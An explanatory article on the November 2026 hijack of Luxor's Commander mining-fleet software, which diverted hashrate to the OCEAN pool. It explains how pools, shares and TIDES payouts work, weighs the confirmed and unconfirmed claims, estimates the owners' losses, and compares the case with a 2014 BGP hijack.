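# The Luxor mining hijack of November 2026 and the warning of an AI "dark forest"

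## Bitcoin mining, mining pools and fleet-management software

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank or bookkeeper. Its record of payments, the block chain, grows by one block of transactions about every ten minutes. Miners guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, using machines that do nothing else, and whoever finds it first adds the next block and collects new bitcoins. Luxor Technology Corporation, a Seattle company, sells software and services to miners. On 14 November 2026, attackers changed settings in one of its products, Commander, and sent customers' computing power to another mining pool. Luxor's chief executive, Nick Hansen, blamed an attack that used AI.

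### What a mining machine computes

A mining machine runs the header of a proposed block, an 80-byte summary of its contents, through a hash function. This is a fixed procedure that turns any input into a number that looks random. Bitcoin applies the function SHA-256 twice, according to *Bitcoin mining difficulty* (2026), and the output is a number from 0 to 2²⁵⁶ − 1. If it is below a threshold called the target, the block is valid and the miner collects the reward. Otherwise the machine changes the nonce, a four-byte counter in the header, and hashes again. A failed guess reveals nothing about the next one, so a miner can improve its chances only by making more guesses per second.

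Miners call that speed the hashrate. It is the number of guesses (hashes) that a machine or group of machines makes per second, usually measured in TH/s (10¹² hashes per second), PH/s (10¹⁵) or EH/s (10¹⁸). Blockstream, a Bitcoin technology company, says that one modern machine, Bitmain's Antminer S21, runs at 200 TH/s and uses about 3.5 kilowatts. At that rate, the machine tries all 4.3 billion values of the nonce in about twenty millionths of a second and then needs a new header.

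Difficulty is a measure of how low the target lies. At difficulty 1 a valid hash has to begin with 32 zero bits, which takes 2³² attempts on average. At difficulty D it takes D × 2³² attempts. Every 2,016 blocks the network resets D, raising it if those blocks came faster than one per ten minutes and lowering it if they came more slowly. Nobody can count the world's mining machines, but difficulty gives their combined hashrate indirectly, by a formula that Bitcoin Wiki's *Difficulty* derives. If a block takes D × 2³² guesses and the network finds one every 600 seconds, then

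hashrate = D × 2³² / 600 seconds.

Bitcoin's mining difficulty fell 9.13% to 134,823,837,323,272.7 at the reset of 14 November 2026, according to public network data cited in NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room* (2026). At that difficulty, a block took about 5.79 × 10²³ guesses on average. Finding one every 600 seconds, Bitcoin's target, requires about 9.65 × 10²⁰ hashes per second, or 965 EH/s.

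The difficulty cut fell on the day of the hijack by coincidence. The network calculates each adjustment from the time the previous 2,016 blocks took, in this case 15.4 days from 29 October. Stolen machines also keep mining, so theft does not lower the total hashrate.

The 965 EH/s is an average over those 15 days, not a reading for 14 November itself. Over the next 13 days, blocks arrived every 9 minutes 18 seconds on average, and BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) calculates an average of 1,038 EH/s from that rate. Shorter windows are too noisy to be useful because miners find blocks at random. In an example in *What is the Bitcoin Network's Real Hashrate?*, the last block implied 4,470 EH/s and the last five implied 375 EH/s. Any estimate of a group of machines' share of the network on a particular day is therefore accurate to within several percent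 of its own value at best.

Difficulty also determines how much a machine can expect to earn. Each block pays a subsidy of 3.125 bitcoins plus the fees of the transactions in it, which added less than 1% in November. BTC Mining Markets gives an expected subsidy of 0.000466 bitcoin a day for each PH/s at the mid-November difficulty. An S21 would get a fifth of that, or about $6 a day with bitcoin at $64,115, its price at the time of the reset. The machine uses 84 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, so its owner breaks even on power alone at about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. A thief would gain little from one such machine, but 5,000 of them make 1 EH/s, which earned close to $30,000 a day.

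### Pools, shares and pool settings

At the same difficulty, an S21 working alone would find a block about once every 92 years on average, though it could find one in the first week or never. Miners reduce this uncertainty by joining a mining pool, which combines many miners' hashrate and divides the rewards among them. Luxor reported 43.7 EH/s for its own pool at the end of 2025, and a pool of that size would have found a block about every 3.7 hours at the November difficulty. Some pools are far larger. Roberts (2026), in *Bitcoin mining giant Foundry adds new pool for privacy-focused Zcash*, put the Foundry pool at around 31% of all Bitcoin production in April.

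A pool has to know how much work each member does, but it cannot watch the machines. According to the *Mining* chapter of Bitcoin's developer documentation, the pool sets a second target, much easier than the network's, and asks members for every header whose hash falls below it. Each of these headers is called a share. Most shares are not valid blocks, but a machine can produce them at a steady rate only by making the guesses, so the number of shares is a fair estimate of work done. If the pool's target is 100 times easier than the network's, one share in 100 will on average also be a valid block, and the pool can pay a hundredth of its payout for each share.

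A member cannot keep a winning share for itself, and nobody can transfer a share to another pool later. The header that the machine hashed commits to a list of transactions, which usually includes the reward payment to the pool. Changing the payee changes the header and its hash, so the work would have to start again. The owner of a diverted machine therefore cannot recover the work it did on another pool's headers.

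Pools pay miners for shares in different ways. Luxor's pool pays a rate based on "full pay-per-share", in which each share earns its expected part of the subsidy and fees, regardless of how many blocks the pool finds that day. The pool OCEAN uses its own method, TIDES, which credits work within a moving window of recent shares.

These payments depend on a mining machine's pool settings, which determine which pool it works for and who gets the credit. In its setup guide, Luxor asks pool customers for the pool's server address, a password, and a worker name that combines the customer's account with a label for the machine. The pool credits that account. OCEAN uses a Bitcoin address instead of an account. Simple Mining's *How do I change my mining pool?*, a help page from a company that looks after other people's machines, notes that OCEAN requires no registration or identity check. The page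 also warns clients that they cannot recover funds sent to a wrong address.

A share proves that some machine did the work, but not who owns that machine. Whoever writes the pool settings therefore decides who gets paid, while the owner still pays for the electricity. Hashrate hijacking means making someone else's mining machines work for a pool account that their owner did not choose. A hijacked machine can look healthy on site, since it draws the same power and makes guesses at the same rate as before, but its shares stop arriving at the owner's pool.

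### From the machine to the dashboard

The simplest way to change a machine's pool is to open its settings page from a computer on the same network and enter the new pool's details. This depends only on the machine and its firmware, the built-in software that runs the chips, adjusts their frequency and voltage, and stores the pool settings. Makers such as Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan ship machines with their own firmware, but many owners replace it with another company's to improve the machine's performance.

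One technician can configure ten machines by hand, but configuring the 5,000 machines in 1 EH/s would take two working weeks at a minute each. Large sites therefore use fleet-management software, which monitors and configures many mining machines from one place. Luxor's version, Commander, adds two more layers of control. The first is a small program, which Luxor calls an agent, that runs on a server at the site. It scans the local network for mining machines and reports their hashrate, temperature, power use and errors. The second is the dashboard, a web application in Luxor's cloud where the operator sees the fleet and gives commands. The dashboard sends commands to the agent, which passes them to each machine's firmware.

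Luxor's *Agents* says that the machines carry on mining if the agent loses its connection. New commands wait in a queue until the agent is back. An operator would want this in an ordinary outage, but cutting the connection to keep out further commands does not undo a setting that has already reached the machines. To change that setting, the operator has to restore the link or go back to changing machines on site.

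The person using the dashboard does not necessarily own the machines. Hosting companies supply the building, power and technicians for clients who have bought the hardware, and Luxor's *Settings* shows that operators can list these clients in Commander. At Simple Mining, clients who want a different pool must file a support ticket, and staff make the change. One operator's account can therefore control the income of many owners who never log in to it.

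### Luxor and Commander

Luxor has been in the mining business since 2017. It runs a mining pool, Luxor Pool, and in March 2023 it launched LuxOS, a replacement firmware for mining machines. It also trades machines and electricity, deals in contracts on future hashrate, and publishes the data and research site Hashrate Index. Customers can buy one product without the others. Commander, for example, does not require LuxOS and also works with the stock firmware of Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan. Luxor says that LuxOS and these three manufacturers' firmware together cover most of the world's mining machines.

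Luxor launched Commander on 1 April 2026 as "a single control layer" for a mining company's entire fleet (Luxor, 2026). (*Getting Started with Commander* distinguishes it from an older desktop program of the same name, which installs LuxOS.) Luxor argued that large miners typically deal with four or five vendors whose systems do not exchange data, so they end up making decisions by hand or not at all. Commander was meant to combine monitoring, commands and market data. One component, Intelligent Miner, compares electricity prices with mining income every five minutes and automatically raises or lowers the machines' power.

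The function that matters most for the events of November is bulk control. From a filtered list of machines, an operator can select hundreds or thousands and send them all the same command: reboot, sleep, wake up, set a power target, install LuxOS, or change pool settings. "Managing miners one at a time doesn't scale," Luxor's *Bulk Actions* tells customers, and the arithmetic above supports that claim. Hashrate Index's *Introducing Commander* gives the price of the full version as $100 per megawatt per month or a small addition to the pool fee. For machines that draw 3.5 kilowatts, the per-megawatt price comes to about 35 cents per machine per month. The free version is mostly for viewing machines, and its only bulk command is to install or update LuxOS.

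Luxor's published figures describe its whole business and don't show how many machines Commander controls. At the end of 2025, before Commander's launch, Luxor had 97 staff and more than 3,000 customers in 115 countries who sold hashrate through its platform. Its pool had 43.7 EH/s, roughly 4% of the network at the time, and LuxOS ran on machines with 39.6 EH/s. These two figures can't be added together, because the same machine can run LuxOS and mine at Luxor Pool. By April 2026 LuxOS was on more than 300,000 machines, according to The Block's *Luxor, MicroBT deepen ties with $100 million mining rig deal* (2026).

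The announcement of Commander is the most likely source of confusion, because its two versions give different figures. On its own website, Luxor wrote that it managed over 1 gigawatt of mining and data-centre computing through its platform. In the version distributed by PR Newswire, Luxor (2026) instead counted over 500,000 machines "in the Luxor ecosystem". Neither figure can be a count of Commander's users, whom Luxor was only then inviting to sign up, and Luxor had already used the gigawatt figure in October 2025 to launch its energy business. None of these figures, including the 500,000 machines, shows how many machines the November hijack could have reached.

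Luxor built several safeguards into Commander. An administrator can give a colleague view-only access or access to certain sites. Before a bulk command runs, the operator sees a preview with the number of machines it will affect, and can split the job into batches with pauses between them, although by default every machine changes at once. A log records each command's time, origin and result on every machine. Operators can also set a rule that restores pool settings when they drift from the intended ones. These safeguards protect well against mistakes such as selecting the wrong machines. They are weaker against an intruder with an administrator's powers, because the same dashboard controls the batches and the rules, and a log helps only once somebody reads it. Luxor also passed two outside audits of its internal controls, SOC 1 and SOC 2, but they are limited evidence of Commander's security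 because Luxor (2026) dates both to January, almost three months before the company launched Commander.

Other companies' products involve the same trade-off. Hashrate Index's *Top 5 Bitcoin Mining Fleet Management Software for 2026* lists five rivals, among them Foreman and HiveOS, and treats switching pools across entire fleets as a core function of such software. This saves an operator weeks of labour, but it also means that a mistake or a stolen login can affect every machine under the account. A cloud service adds a larger risk because many operators' accounts depend on one vendor's systems, and a fault there can affect the machines of companies that made no mistake.

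## The hijack of 14 November 2026: what is confirmed and what is not

On the evening of Saturday 14 November 2026, one fault in Commander exposed several mining companies at once. Luxor has admitted that attackers used the software to redirect the hashrate of just over a dozen customer accounts. It has not confirmed the headline figures of 64,000 machines and 13 EH/s. Much of the other information about the hijack comes from a hosting company, a public dashboard and anonymous operators.

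### The night and the day after

The diversion started at about 8 p.m. US Central time (2 a.m. Sunday UTC), according to 品傳媒's *6.4萬台比特幣礦機遭劫持 13 EH/s算力被導向OCEAN礦池、攻擊者未挖出區塊* (2026), a Taiwanese news site's AI-assisted digest of reports by two cryptocurrency outlets, MarsBit and Gokhshtein Media. CoinLab's *Luxor confirms Commander breach* (2026) gives the same time, about 9 p.m. Eastern. Neither article cites a witness or a log for the time, so both may rely on the same original report.

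The attackers gave the machines new pool settings, which sent their work to OCEAN and credited it to a Bitcoin address that did not belong to the owners. CoreX Hosting, which hosts mining machines for clients, raised the first public alarm, saying that some machines had switched to another pool without authorisation. Another operator, whom 品傳媒 does not name, reported losing control of an entire site.

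The total hashrate on OCEAN's dashboard climbed quickly to nearly 50 EH/s and then fell back to about 40 EH/s. Some operators named Commander as the likely way in, but this was still a suspicion when 品傳媒 last updated its article, at 10:30 a.m. Central on 15 November. The article still listed a statement from Luxor among the things to watch for.

According to Luxor's account, as reported by CoinLab, an internal monitoring system flagged the redirection, on-call engineers closed the hole in about two hours, and they then began returning machines to their original settings. CoreX spoke publicly first, but Luxor may have noticed the problem earlier. Neither company's time of discovery is public.

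EconoTimes' *Luxor Confirms Commander Breach Affecting More Than 10 Customer Accounts* (2026) reported Luxor's confirmation at 1:49 p.m. Central on 15 November, just under 18 hours after the hijack reportedly began. Luxor may have contacted the affected customers sooner. About two hours later, EconoTimes' *Luxor CEO Describes AI Role in Commander Hashrate Diversion* (2026) reported that Hansen attributed the attack to AI. Hansen also said that Luxor would examine the incident and apologise to the affected clients. According to Luxor, Commander was working normally again by 16 November.

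### Who made which claim

Luxor does not appear to have posted a statement about the incident on its own website, and the news articles that report its words paraphrase them slightly differently. EconoTimes reported "more than 10" accounts, Radar Digital's *Attack on Luxor diverts Bitcoin mining rewards* (2026) reported "just over a dozen", and Brooks (2026), in *Luxor*, reported "more than a dozen" clients. Thirteen or fourteen accounts would fit all three. The number of owners who lost income could be much higher if some of these accounts belonged to hosting companies.

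| Claim | Who made it | Evidence by 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers redirected hashrate through Commander | Some operators, then Luxor | Luxor's own admission |
| Just over a dozen customer accounts lost hashrate | Luxor | No outside count |
| Luxor patched the fault in about two hours | Luxor | No published log |
| No data left Luxor's systems, and its other services were safe | Luxor | No published evidence |
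| The hashrate went to OCEAN | Press reports | A rise on OCEAN's dashboard and later payments from the pool |
| The diverted hashrate was about 13 EH/s | Early press reports, partly citing CoreX | No confirmation from Luxor |
| The attack hit about 64,000 machines | Early press reports | No confirmation from Luxor |
| Similar changes happened some days earlier | Unnamed operators | None |

Commander's role is the best established of these claims. Luxor had launched the product only seven months earlier and had nothing to gain by naming it as the attackers' way in, so its admission is strong evidence even without an outside investigation. CoinLab reports the admission in its first sentence but later describes Commander's role as a suspicion, probably because that passage was left over from coverage earlier that day.

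Luxor's reassurances warrant more caution. Within two days of the attack, it said that nobody had extracted data from its systems and that the attackers had not compromised Luxor Pool or LuxOS. This may well be true, but Luxor has an interest in customers believing it and had little time to search its records. The claim about data also doesn't rule out an intruder reading information without copying it out. Even if LuxOS was safe, machines running it could still have been diverted, because Commander can change their pool settings without anyone breaking into the firmware.

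Later reports contradicted some early claims within a day. On 15 November CoinLab wrote that the attackers' payout address had received nothing, but by the next morning CoinDesk had found three payments to an address that CoreX had linked to the attack.

### Testing 64,000 machines against 13 EH/s

If both headline figures are right, the average speed of a hijacked machine was

13 × 10¹⁸ hashes per second / 64,000 machines ≈ 203 × 10¹² hashes per second,

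or 203 TH/s. This is plausible for modern hardware, as an Antminer S21 runs at 200 TH/s. Many older machines would have pulled the average down, so the figures imply that the affected sites had mostly recent equipment.

The match is so close that one figure may have been calculated from the other. Multiplying 64,000 machines by 200 TH/s, the speed of an S21, gives 12.8 EH/s, which most people would round to 13. Dividing 12.8 EH/s by the same speed gives exactly 64,000 machines. If either figure was calculated this way, their agreement would not be independent evidence for either one. CoinLab calls both numbers estimates, and neither it nor 品傳媒 explains how anyone counted the machines.

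The hashrate is more likely than the machine count to be a real measurement. A pool can estimate the hashrate behind a payout address from the shares it receives, and CoreX had identified an address that it linked to the attack. CoreX also reported that the hijacked hashrate later fell from about 13 EH/s to about 100 PH/s. This suggests that CoreX was following a live figure for the whole attack, not just counting its own machines, although the source of that figure is unclear. A pool does not count machines directly, and the number of worker names matches the number of machines only if each machine has its own name.

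OCEAN's dashboard provides a rough check on the reported 13 EH/s. It showed the pool's hashrate falling from nearly 50 to about 40 EH/s, a drop of around 10. The figures are compatible because both dashboard readings are rounded, other miners join and leave the pool, and some hijacked machines may still have been working there at the second reading. A better estimate would need OCEAN's hashrate just before 8 p.m., which neither 品傳媒 nor CoinLab gives.

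The figures also fit the number of accounts. Across 13 accounts, 13 EH/s averages 1 EH/s each, or roughly 4,900 machines drawing 17 megawatts. That would suit the industrial operators for whom Luxor built Commander. All 64,000 machines together would draw about 224 megawatts, less than a quarter of the 1 gigawatt that Luxor said it managed across its platform in April. This does not prove the figures, but the small number of accounts Luxor reported is no reason to reject them.

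The 13 EH/s was only about 1.3% of the Bitcoin network's average hashrate, as implied by the mid-November difficulty. But hijacked machines would have supplied roughly a quarter of the OCEAN pool's displayed hashrate at its peak of nearly 50 EH/s.

Headlines made the figures look more certain than they were. The headline of Maldonado (2026), *64.000 mineros redirigidos, Luxor confirma la brecha en Commander*, puts the machine count beside Luxor's confirmation of the breach, so a reader could easily think Luxor had confirmed the count too. The article's introduction gives 13 EH/s only as a maximum ("up to"). CoinLab's headline likewise pairs the confirmation with 13 EH/s. The Chinese headline of the MarsBit report, as republished by KuCoin, refers to 64,000 mine workers, whereas 品傳媒 correctly refers to machines.

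### Why a two-hour patch does not mean a two-hour diversion

Several reports say that Luxor fixed the fault "within two hours", and Brooks describes the diversion as brief. Coinlabs' *Luxor subisce un attacco a Commander* (2026) specifies that the patch came within two hours of the alarm. The two hours therefore start when Luxor learned of the problem, and the attackers had already changed some machines by then. When the attack began is not public.

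The patch closed the way in, but each hijacked machine kept working for the attackers until Luxor or someone on site restored its settings.

Suppose the attackers changed a machine at 8 p.m., and Luxor noticed at 9 p.m., patched Commander at 11 p.m. and restored that machine at 1 a.m. The machine would have mined for somebody else for five hours, even though Luxor fixed the fault within two hours of noticing it. If a technician on site had spotted the change at 8:30 p.m. and reversed it by hand, the same machine would have lost only half an hour. These times are invented, but they show why the length of the diversion, and therefore the owner's loss, differs from machine to machine.

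The public record allows an upper limit on how long most of the machines were diverted. By 10:30 a.m. Central on 15 November, 14 and a half hours after the reported start, 品傳媒 had published CoreX's report that the hijacked hashrate had dropped to about 100 PH/s. If CoreX was right, more than 99% of the diverted hashrate had left the attackers' account by then. The remaining 100 PH/s is the output of about 500 S21 machines, so a few sites may have taken much longer to recover than the rest. The record gives no comparable lower limit, and the typical diversion could have been far shorter than 14 hours.

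### Reports of earlier changes

Some operators said they had seen similar unauthorised changes to pool settings several days before 14 November. 品傳媒 reports this as a sign that the incident may have been part of a larger attack, but it does not give names, exact dates, the number of machines or the pool that received the hashrate.

If these operators were right, 8 p.m. on 14 November was only the start of the largest wave, and Luxor's monitoring may have missed earlier ones. Luxor might then owe compensation for more days and perhaps to more customers. But pool settings can also change without permission when a colleague selects the wrong machines or a thief gets one operator's password. After a public alarm, people also sometimes wrongly connect small, earlier oddities to it.

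Luxor should be able to check whether the earlier changes went through Commander, and whether they resembled those of 14 November, by comparing Commander's command log with the operators' dates. This would work only if the log is complete and the attackers did not alter it. Luxor has not publicly confirmed or denied the reports.

### Promises and silences up to 6 December

Luxor promised to compensate every affected customer in full. CoinLab describes the terms as payment for the redirected hashrate as if it had mined normally. The sum therefore depends on what the machines would have earned, which usually differs from what the attackers received. Owners still had to pay for electricity, but full replacement of their income would leave them where an ordinary night's mining would have. The diverted work is permanently lost, as 品傳媒 said of the losses, but Luxor can still replace the money.

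To work out what it owes, Luxor needs to know how much hashrate each customer lost and for how long. It also has to choose a rate, since pools pay differently and not all Commander customers mine at Luxor Pool. If Luxor pays a hosting company, the money still has to reach the clients who own the machines. Luxor has not said publicly how it will handle any of this.

On 16 November Radar Digital reported that Luxor had given no total for the losses and had not confirmed that it had finished paying. Brooks also found it unclear whether any compensation had been paid. By 6 December neither Luxor nor any customer had publicly confirmed payment. Luxor may have paid privately, as companies often settle such claims without an announcement.

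Luxor also promised a post-mortem, a complete technical report on the incident, but had not published it by 6 December, three weeks after the attack. That is not unusually long for an investigation, but until the report is out, outsiders cannot check the start time, the number of accounts or the claim that no data left Luxor's systems. Hansen's statement about AI also still lacks technical details.

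OCEAN did not reply publicly either. Its records should show when hashrate for the suspicious address arrived, how large it became and when it stopped. This would allow a check on the 13 EH/s figure that did not depend on Luxor or CoreX. The records would not necessarily identify the attackers, since OCEAN requires no registration.

No police agency had announced an investigation or an arrest. Neither Luxor nor any affected customer had said publicly that it had filed a complaint, though they may have done so privately.

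## What was taken: redirected hashrate and the payments from OCEAN

The attackers took a few hours of the mining machines' work, and OCEAN paid a Bitcoin address for it. They took none of the bitcoin the owners already held. By the morning of 16 November, the address had received about 0.243 bitcoin, worth some $15,700. The owners probably lost more, because the size of the payments implies that the diverted work was worth about 0.65 bitcoin, or $42,000, if OCEAN credited all of it to this one address.

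### Hashrate hijacking and other kinds of theft

A hashrate hijacking changes only who gets the credit for a machine's work. The victim's machines must already be mining and must keep mining, because a pool pays only for valid shares. The hijacker doesn't have to break in. A hosting company could use its own password to hijack its clients' hashrate by secretly crediting one night of their work to itself.

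The stolen income never reaches the owner of the machines. OCEAN pays its members in new bitcoins from the blocks it finds, so the block chain contains no transfer from the owner to the thief. To prove a loss, the owner has to show how many shares the machines would normally have sent to the owner's chosen pool and how many arrived.

Theft from a wallet does leave such a transfer, because the thief obtains the secret keys that authorise payments and moves coins the victim already owns. Fortune (2026) described a weakness that could allow such theft in Coldcard, a small device that keeps Bitcoin keys offline. A 2021 software update had made the device's recovery phrases, the lists of words used to restore a wallet, less random than they should have been. A wallet thief can take years of savings in one transaction, whereas a hijacker gets only what the machines earn until somebody notices.

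Cryptojacking means secretly running mining software on computers that their owners use for something else. Its victims lose electricity and computing speed but no mining income, because they were not mining before. Sophos, a security company, traces reports of criminal Bitcoin mining back to 2011, when researchers analysed a network of infected computers that installed mining software. Specialised machines are far more lucrative to hijack, because an Antminer S21 makes millions of times as many guesses a second as an ordinary computer's processor.

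In November, OCEAN received valid shares and paid the address that came with them, as it would for any member. Nothing public suggests that anyone broke into the pool itself. A thief who broke into a pool's account system could take balances that members had not yet withdrawn, or replace their payout addresses, and members would be at risk whatever software managed their machines.

The hijack was also far too small for a majority attack, in which somebody with more than half of the network's hashrate builds a longer chain of blocks and so reverses recent payments. That would have taken about 37 times the diverted 13 EH/s. A thief who only collects a pool member's payments gains no say in which transactions go into the blocks that member works on, because the pool normally decides that.

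### Why early reports found no earnings

On 15 November, CoinLab and 品傳媒 reported that the attackers had mined no blocks and earned nothing. Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news site, then counted two payments from OCEAN, totalling about 0.162 bitcoin. On 16 November, CoinDesk counted three payments, totalling about 0.243 bitcoin, according to Radar Digital's summary.

The two later counts are consistent, since both work out at 0.081 bitcoin per payment. CoinDesk probably saw the same two payments as Cointelegraph and one more. The early reports may also have been right that no block had been found during the attack, but they were wrong to treat this as ruling out later payments, because OCEAN continues to pay for work long after a machine has done it.

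OCEAN's method, TIDES, is the subject of Hughes (2024), in *TIDES Technical Documentation*. The pool adds every valid share to the top of a log, in order of arrival, and weights it by the work it represents. When any member finds a block, the pool counts back from the top of the log until it has covered eight blocks' worth of work. This stretch of the log is the window. Everyone with shares in it gets a part of the new block's reward:

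payment = block reward × (member's work in the window / total work in the window).

In Hughes's example, a member who did 5% of the work in the window gets 0.3125 bitcoins of a 6.25-bitcoin reward, less the pool's fee.

OCEAN keeps a share in its log after paying for it, and the share earns again with every block the pool finds until newer shares push it out of the window. On average, a share earns eight times, and each payment is about an eighth of what the share is worth. The number of payments varies with the pool's luck, and about one share in 3,000 never earns anything. Hughes presents the delay as an advantage for members, who still receive some income while their machines are off for maintenance or to save electricity. A hijacker likewise continues to receive payments after the machines have gone back to their owners.

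Sazmining (2026), a company that runs mining machines for clients, gave the same window of eight blocks in May. At the mid-November difficulty that was

8 × 134.8 × 10¹² × 2³² ≈ 4.63 × 10²⁴ guesses,

or as many as the whole Bitcoin network makes in 80 minutes. OCEAN is much smaller. At 40 EH/s, the level to which its dashboard fell back after the peak, the pool needs about 32 hours to fill the window. A share that arrived at 8 p.m. Central on Saturday could therefore keep earning until about 4 a.m. on Monday.

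OCEAN could easily have found no block during a short attack. At its peak of nearly 50 EH/s, it would have found one about every 3.2 hours on average, with about a 54% chance of finding none in two hours. In that case, the attackers would not yet have been paid when the machines left, and would have received their first payment with OCEAN's next block.

"Mined no blocks" could also mean that none of the hijacked machines found a block, regardless of whether the rest of the pool did. That would be even less surprising, since 13 EH/s finds a block only about every 12 hours. It also wouldn't affect the attackers' income, because TIDES divides the reward in the same way whichever member finds the block. Hughes notes that a new member who finds a block within moments of joining may get nothing from it, because the pool fixes the division when it hands out the work.

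### How much work the payments represent

The payments allow an estimate of the diverted work that needs neither a count of machines nor a measurement of their speed. Each payment of 0.081 bitcoin was about 2.6% of the 3.125-bitcoin subsidy, so the address held about 2.6% of the window. That is 1.2 × 10²³ guesses. At 13 EH/s, the machines would have made them in

1.2 × 10²³ / (13 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 9,200 seconds,

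or a little under 2.6 hours. Pool and transaction fees are too small to change this result noticeably.

This gives the reported 13 EH/s some support, because 2.6 hours is a believable length for the diversion, but it does not confirm the figure. Half the hashrate for twice as long would have produced the same payments, and 13 EH/s may have been a brief peak.

The calculation is more useful for ruling out a long diversion. According to CoreX's report, most of the machines could have been diverted for up to 14.5 hours. If all 13 EH/s had been diverted for that long, the address would have held about 15% of the window, and each later payment would have been about 0.46 bitcoin. The actual payments were less than a fifth of that. Either the diversion ended much earlier for most machines, or the attackers used other addresses that nobody has reported.

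The hijacked machines supplied roughly a quarter of OCEAN's hashrate at the peak but earned only 2.6% of each block because they had too little time to build up shares in the window. A new member starts with no shares in it and reaches a full portion only after mining for the window's full length, about 26 hours at 50 EH/s. The machines left long before that, but the attackers' small portion lasted for many hours after they had gone.

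### What the address shows about the attackers

CoreX linked the address to the attack, but neither that link nor the payments show who controls it, because OCEAN pays whatever address is in a machine's pool settings. The address might belong to the attackers, an accomplice, or a service that holds coins for many people.

The amounts do not prove the link to the attack either, because an honest member with a steady hashrate of about 1 EH/s would also have held 2.6% of the window and received about 0.081 bitcoin per block. An honest member's payments would have continued later in the week, while payments for Saturday night's work should have stopped during Monday, apart from small sums for any machines still diverted. No later count of the payments appears to be public, although anyone who knows the address can look them up.

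CoinDesk also reported that nobody had moved the coins by Monday morning, but this is little evidence of the attackers' intentions. Some of the coins may not have been spendable yet, because Bitcoin's rules prevent anyone from spending newly created coins until another 100 blocks have followed, which takes about 17 hours.

The victims also could not expect OCEAN to return a balance. At Luxor Pool, earnings build up in an account until the member withdraws them. According to Sazmining (2025), OCEAN pays members directly from each new block once they have earned at least 0.01 bitcoin. Each of the payments was well above that threshold, so the bitcoins went straight to the address and OCEAN had nothing to freeze. OCEAN could perhaps have excluded the address from later blocks, but it evidently had not done so before the third payment.

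### An estimate of the owners' loss

If the machines had stayed at their usual pools, their expected income would have been their part of the network's hashrate multiplied by the bitcoins that the network creates. With six blocks an hour, this gives

13/965 × 6 × 3.125 ≈ 0.25 bitcoin per hour.

The uncertainty in this estimate comes from the hijacked hashrate and the length of the diversion. The uncertainty in the 965 EH/s figure does not affect it, because the expected reward for each guess depends only on the difficulty.

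The following estimates assume a constant 13 EH/s and a bitcoin price of $64,115. They leave out transaction fees, which would add less than 1%, and pool fees, which would subtract about as much.

| Time at 13 EH/s | Estimated loss in bitcoin | Estimated loss in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.25 | $16,000 |
| 2 hours | 0.51 | $32,000 |
| 2.6 hours, as the payments imply | 0.65 | $42,000 |
| 5 hours | 1.26 | $81,000 |
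| 14.5 hours | 3.66 | $235,000 |

The two-hour estimate matches only the time Luxor took to patch Commander. The estimate of 0.65 bitcoin is better supported because it is based on the payments. It would be the same whether the hijacked hashrate was 8 EH/s or 20 EH/s, since only the estimated duration would change. It would be too low if the attackers also used other addresses, and too high if some of the work credited to this address was unrelated to the attack.

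The $42,000 loss was small for an incident of this size, averaging about $3,200 for each of the 13 customer accounts, or about 65 cents for each of the 64,000 machines. An industrial miner would barely notice such a sum in a month's accounts. The danger to the owners was the rate of loss, which would have been about $390,000 a day if the machines had stayed redirected.

### Why loss, receipts and compensation differ

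The amount the attackers received depended on how many blocks OCEAN found. The pool could expect to find eight while the diverted work was in the window, which would have paid the address about 0.65 bitcoin, the same as the owners' estimated loss. CoinDesk found only three payments. A pool that expects eight blocks finds three or fewer about 4% of the time, so OCEAN may have had an unlucky weekend, or there may have been further payments after CoinDesk's count. If OCEAN was unlucky, nobody received the missing 0.4 bitcoin, because the pool keeps no reserve to make up for blocks it fails to find.

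OCEAN's other members did not pay for the attackers' income. The extra machines reduced each member's share of a block's reward but helped the pool find blocks more often. Hughes explains that these effects cancel out over time, because if a pool's hashrate doubles, a member earns half as much per block but twice as often.

The owners also lost income while machines restarted or stood idle for a technician to check them. The attackers earned nothing from those machines during that time either, so the payments from OCEAN don't reflect the downtime, and the full loss was probably somewhat above the estimate. Extra wages for the technicians would add to it.

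Luxor promised to pay customers as if their machines had mined normally, which gives another figure again because customers are paid in different ways. Luxor Pool pays a set rate per share, so a customer's missed income there is easy to calculate once Luxor knows how many shares are missing. "Normally" is harder to define for a customer whose income depends on luck. A miner with 1 EH/s and no pool would find a block about once a week. In 2.6 hours it had a 1.6% chance of earning 3.125 bitcoins and a 98.4% chance of earning nothing. The fair payment is the average, about 0.05 bitcoin.

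The currency of repayment also matters a little. Bitcoin's price moved between about $62,000 and $65,000 that weekend, so the dollar value of 0.65 bitcoin could vary by about $2,000 depending on which price Luxor used. Repaying customers in bitcoin would make the conversion unnecessary.

Luxor should be able to afford any of these sums. Sazmining (2026) gives Luxor's pool fee as 0.7%. If every member paid that rate, a pool of 43.7 EH/s, the size Luxor reported for the end of 2025, would have collected about 0.14 bitcoin a day in fees in November. Compensation of 0.65 bitcoin would then equal less than five days of those fees, before Luxor's other expenses. Losing the trust of customers who gave Commander control of their machines could cost Luxor much more.

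### An earlier diversion in 2014

Criminals were redirecting miners' work long before Commander existed. *BGP Hijacking for Cryptocurrency Profit* (Litke and Stewart, 2014), written for the security company Dell SecureWorks, describes an attack that exploited BGP, the system internet providers use to direct traffic between their networks. Between February and May 2014, an unknown attacker repeatedly diverted cryptocurrency miners' connections to a pool the attacker controlled, and kept their earnings. Litke and Stewart counted 51 affected networks belonging to 19 internet providers and estimated the proceeds at $83,000 in slightly more than four months.

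*BGP Hijacker Steals Bitcoins* (McConachie, 2014) reports that the hijacker stole Dogecoin and two smaller currencies as well as Bitcoin, and treats the $83,000 as a minimum. *Hacker Redirects Traffic From 19 Internet Providers to Steal Bitcoins* reports that the total could be higher because the researchers stopped collecting data for several weeks after Stewart broke an ankle. In the same article, Stewart says many miners did not check their machines for weeks and mined for the hijacker all that time.

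The attacker in 2014 made less than $700 a day, while 13 EH/s in November 2026 would have earned $83,000 in about five hours. The gap is so large mostly because mining has grown into an industry where one account can control thousands of machines, and software can change all their settings at once. But the 2026 attackers had much less time, and the work they diverted was worth only about half of what the 2014 attacker collected. No AI model in 2014 could have planned or carried out that earlier theft, so diverting hashrate is not in itself a sign that AI was involved.

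## What "AI-enabled" can mean and what has been shown here

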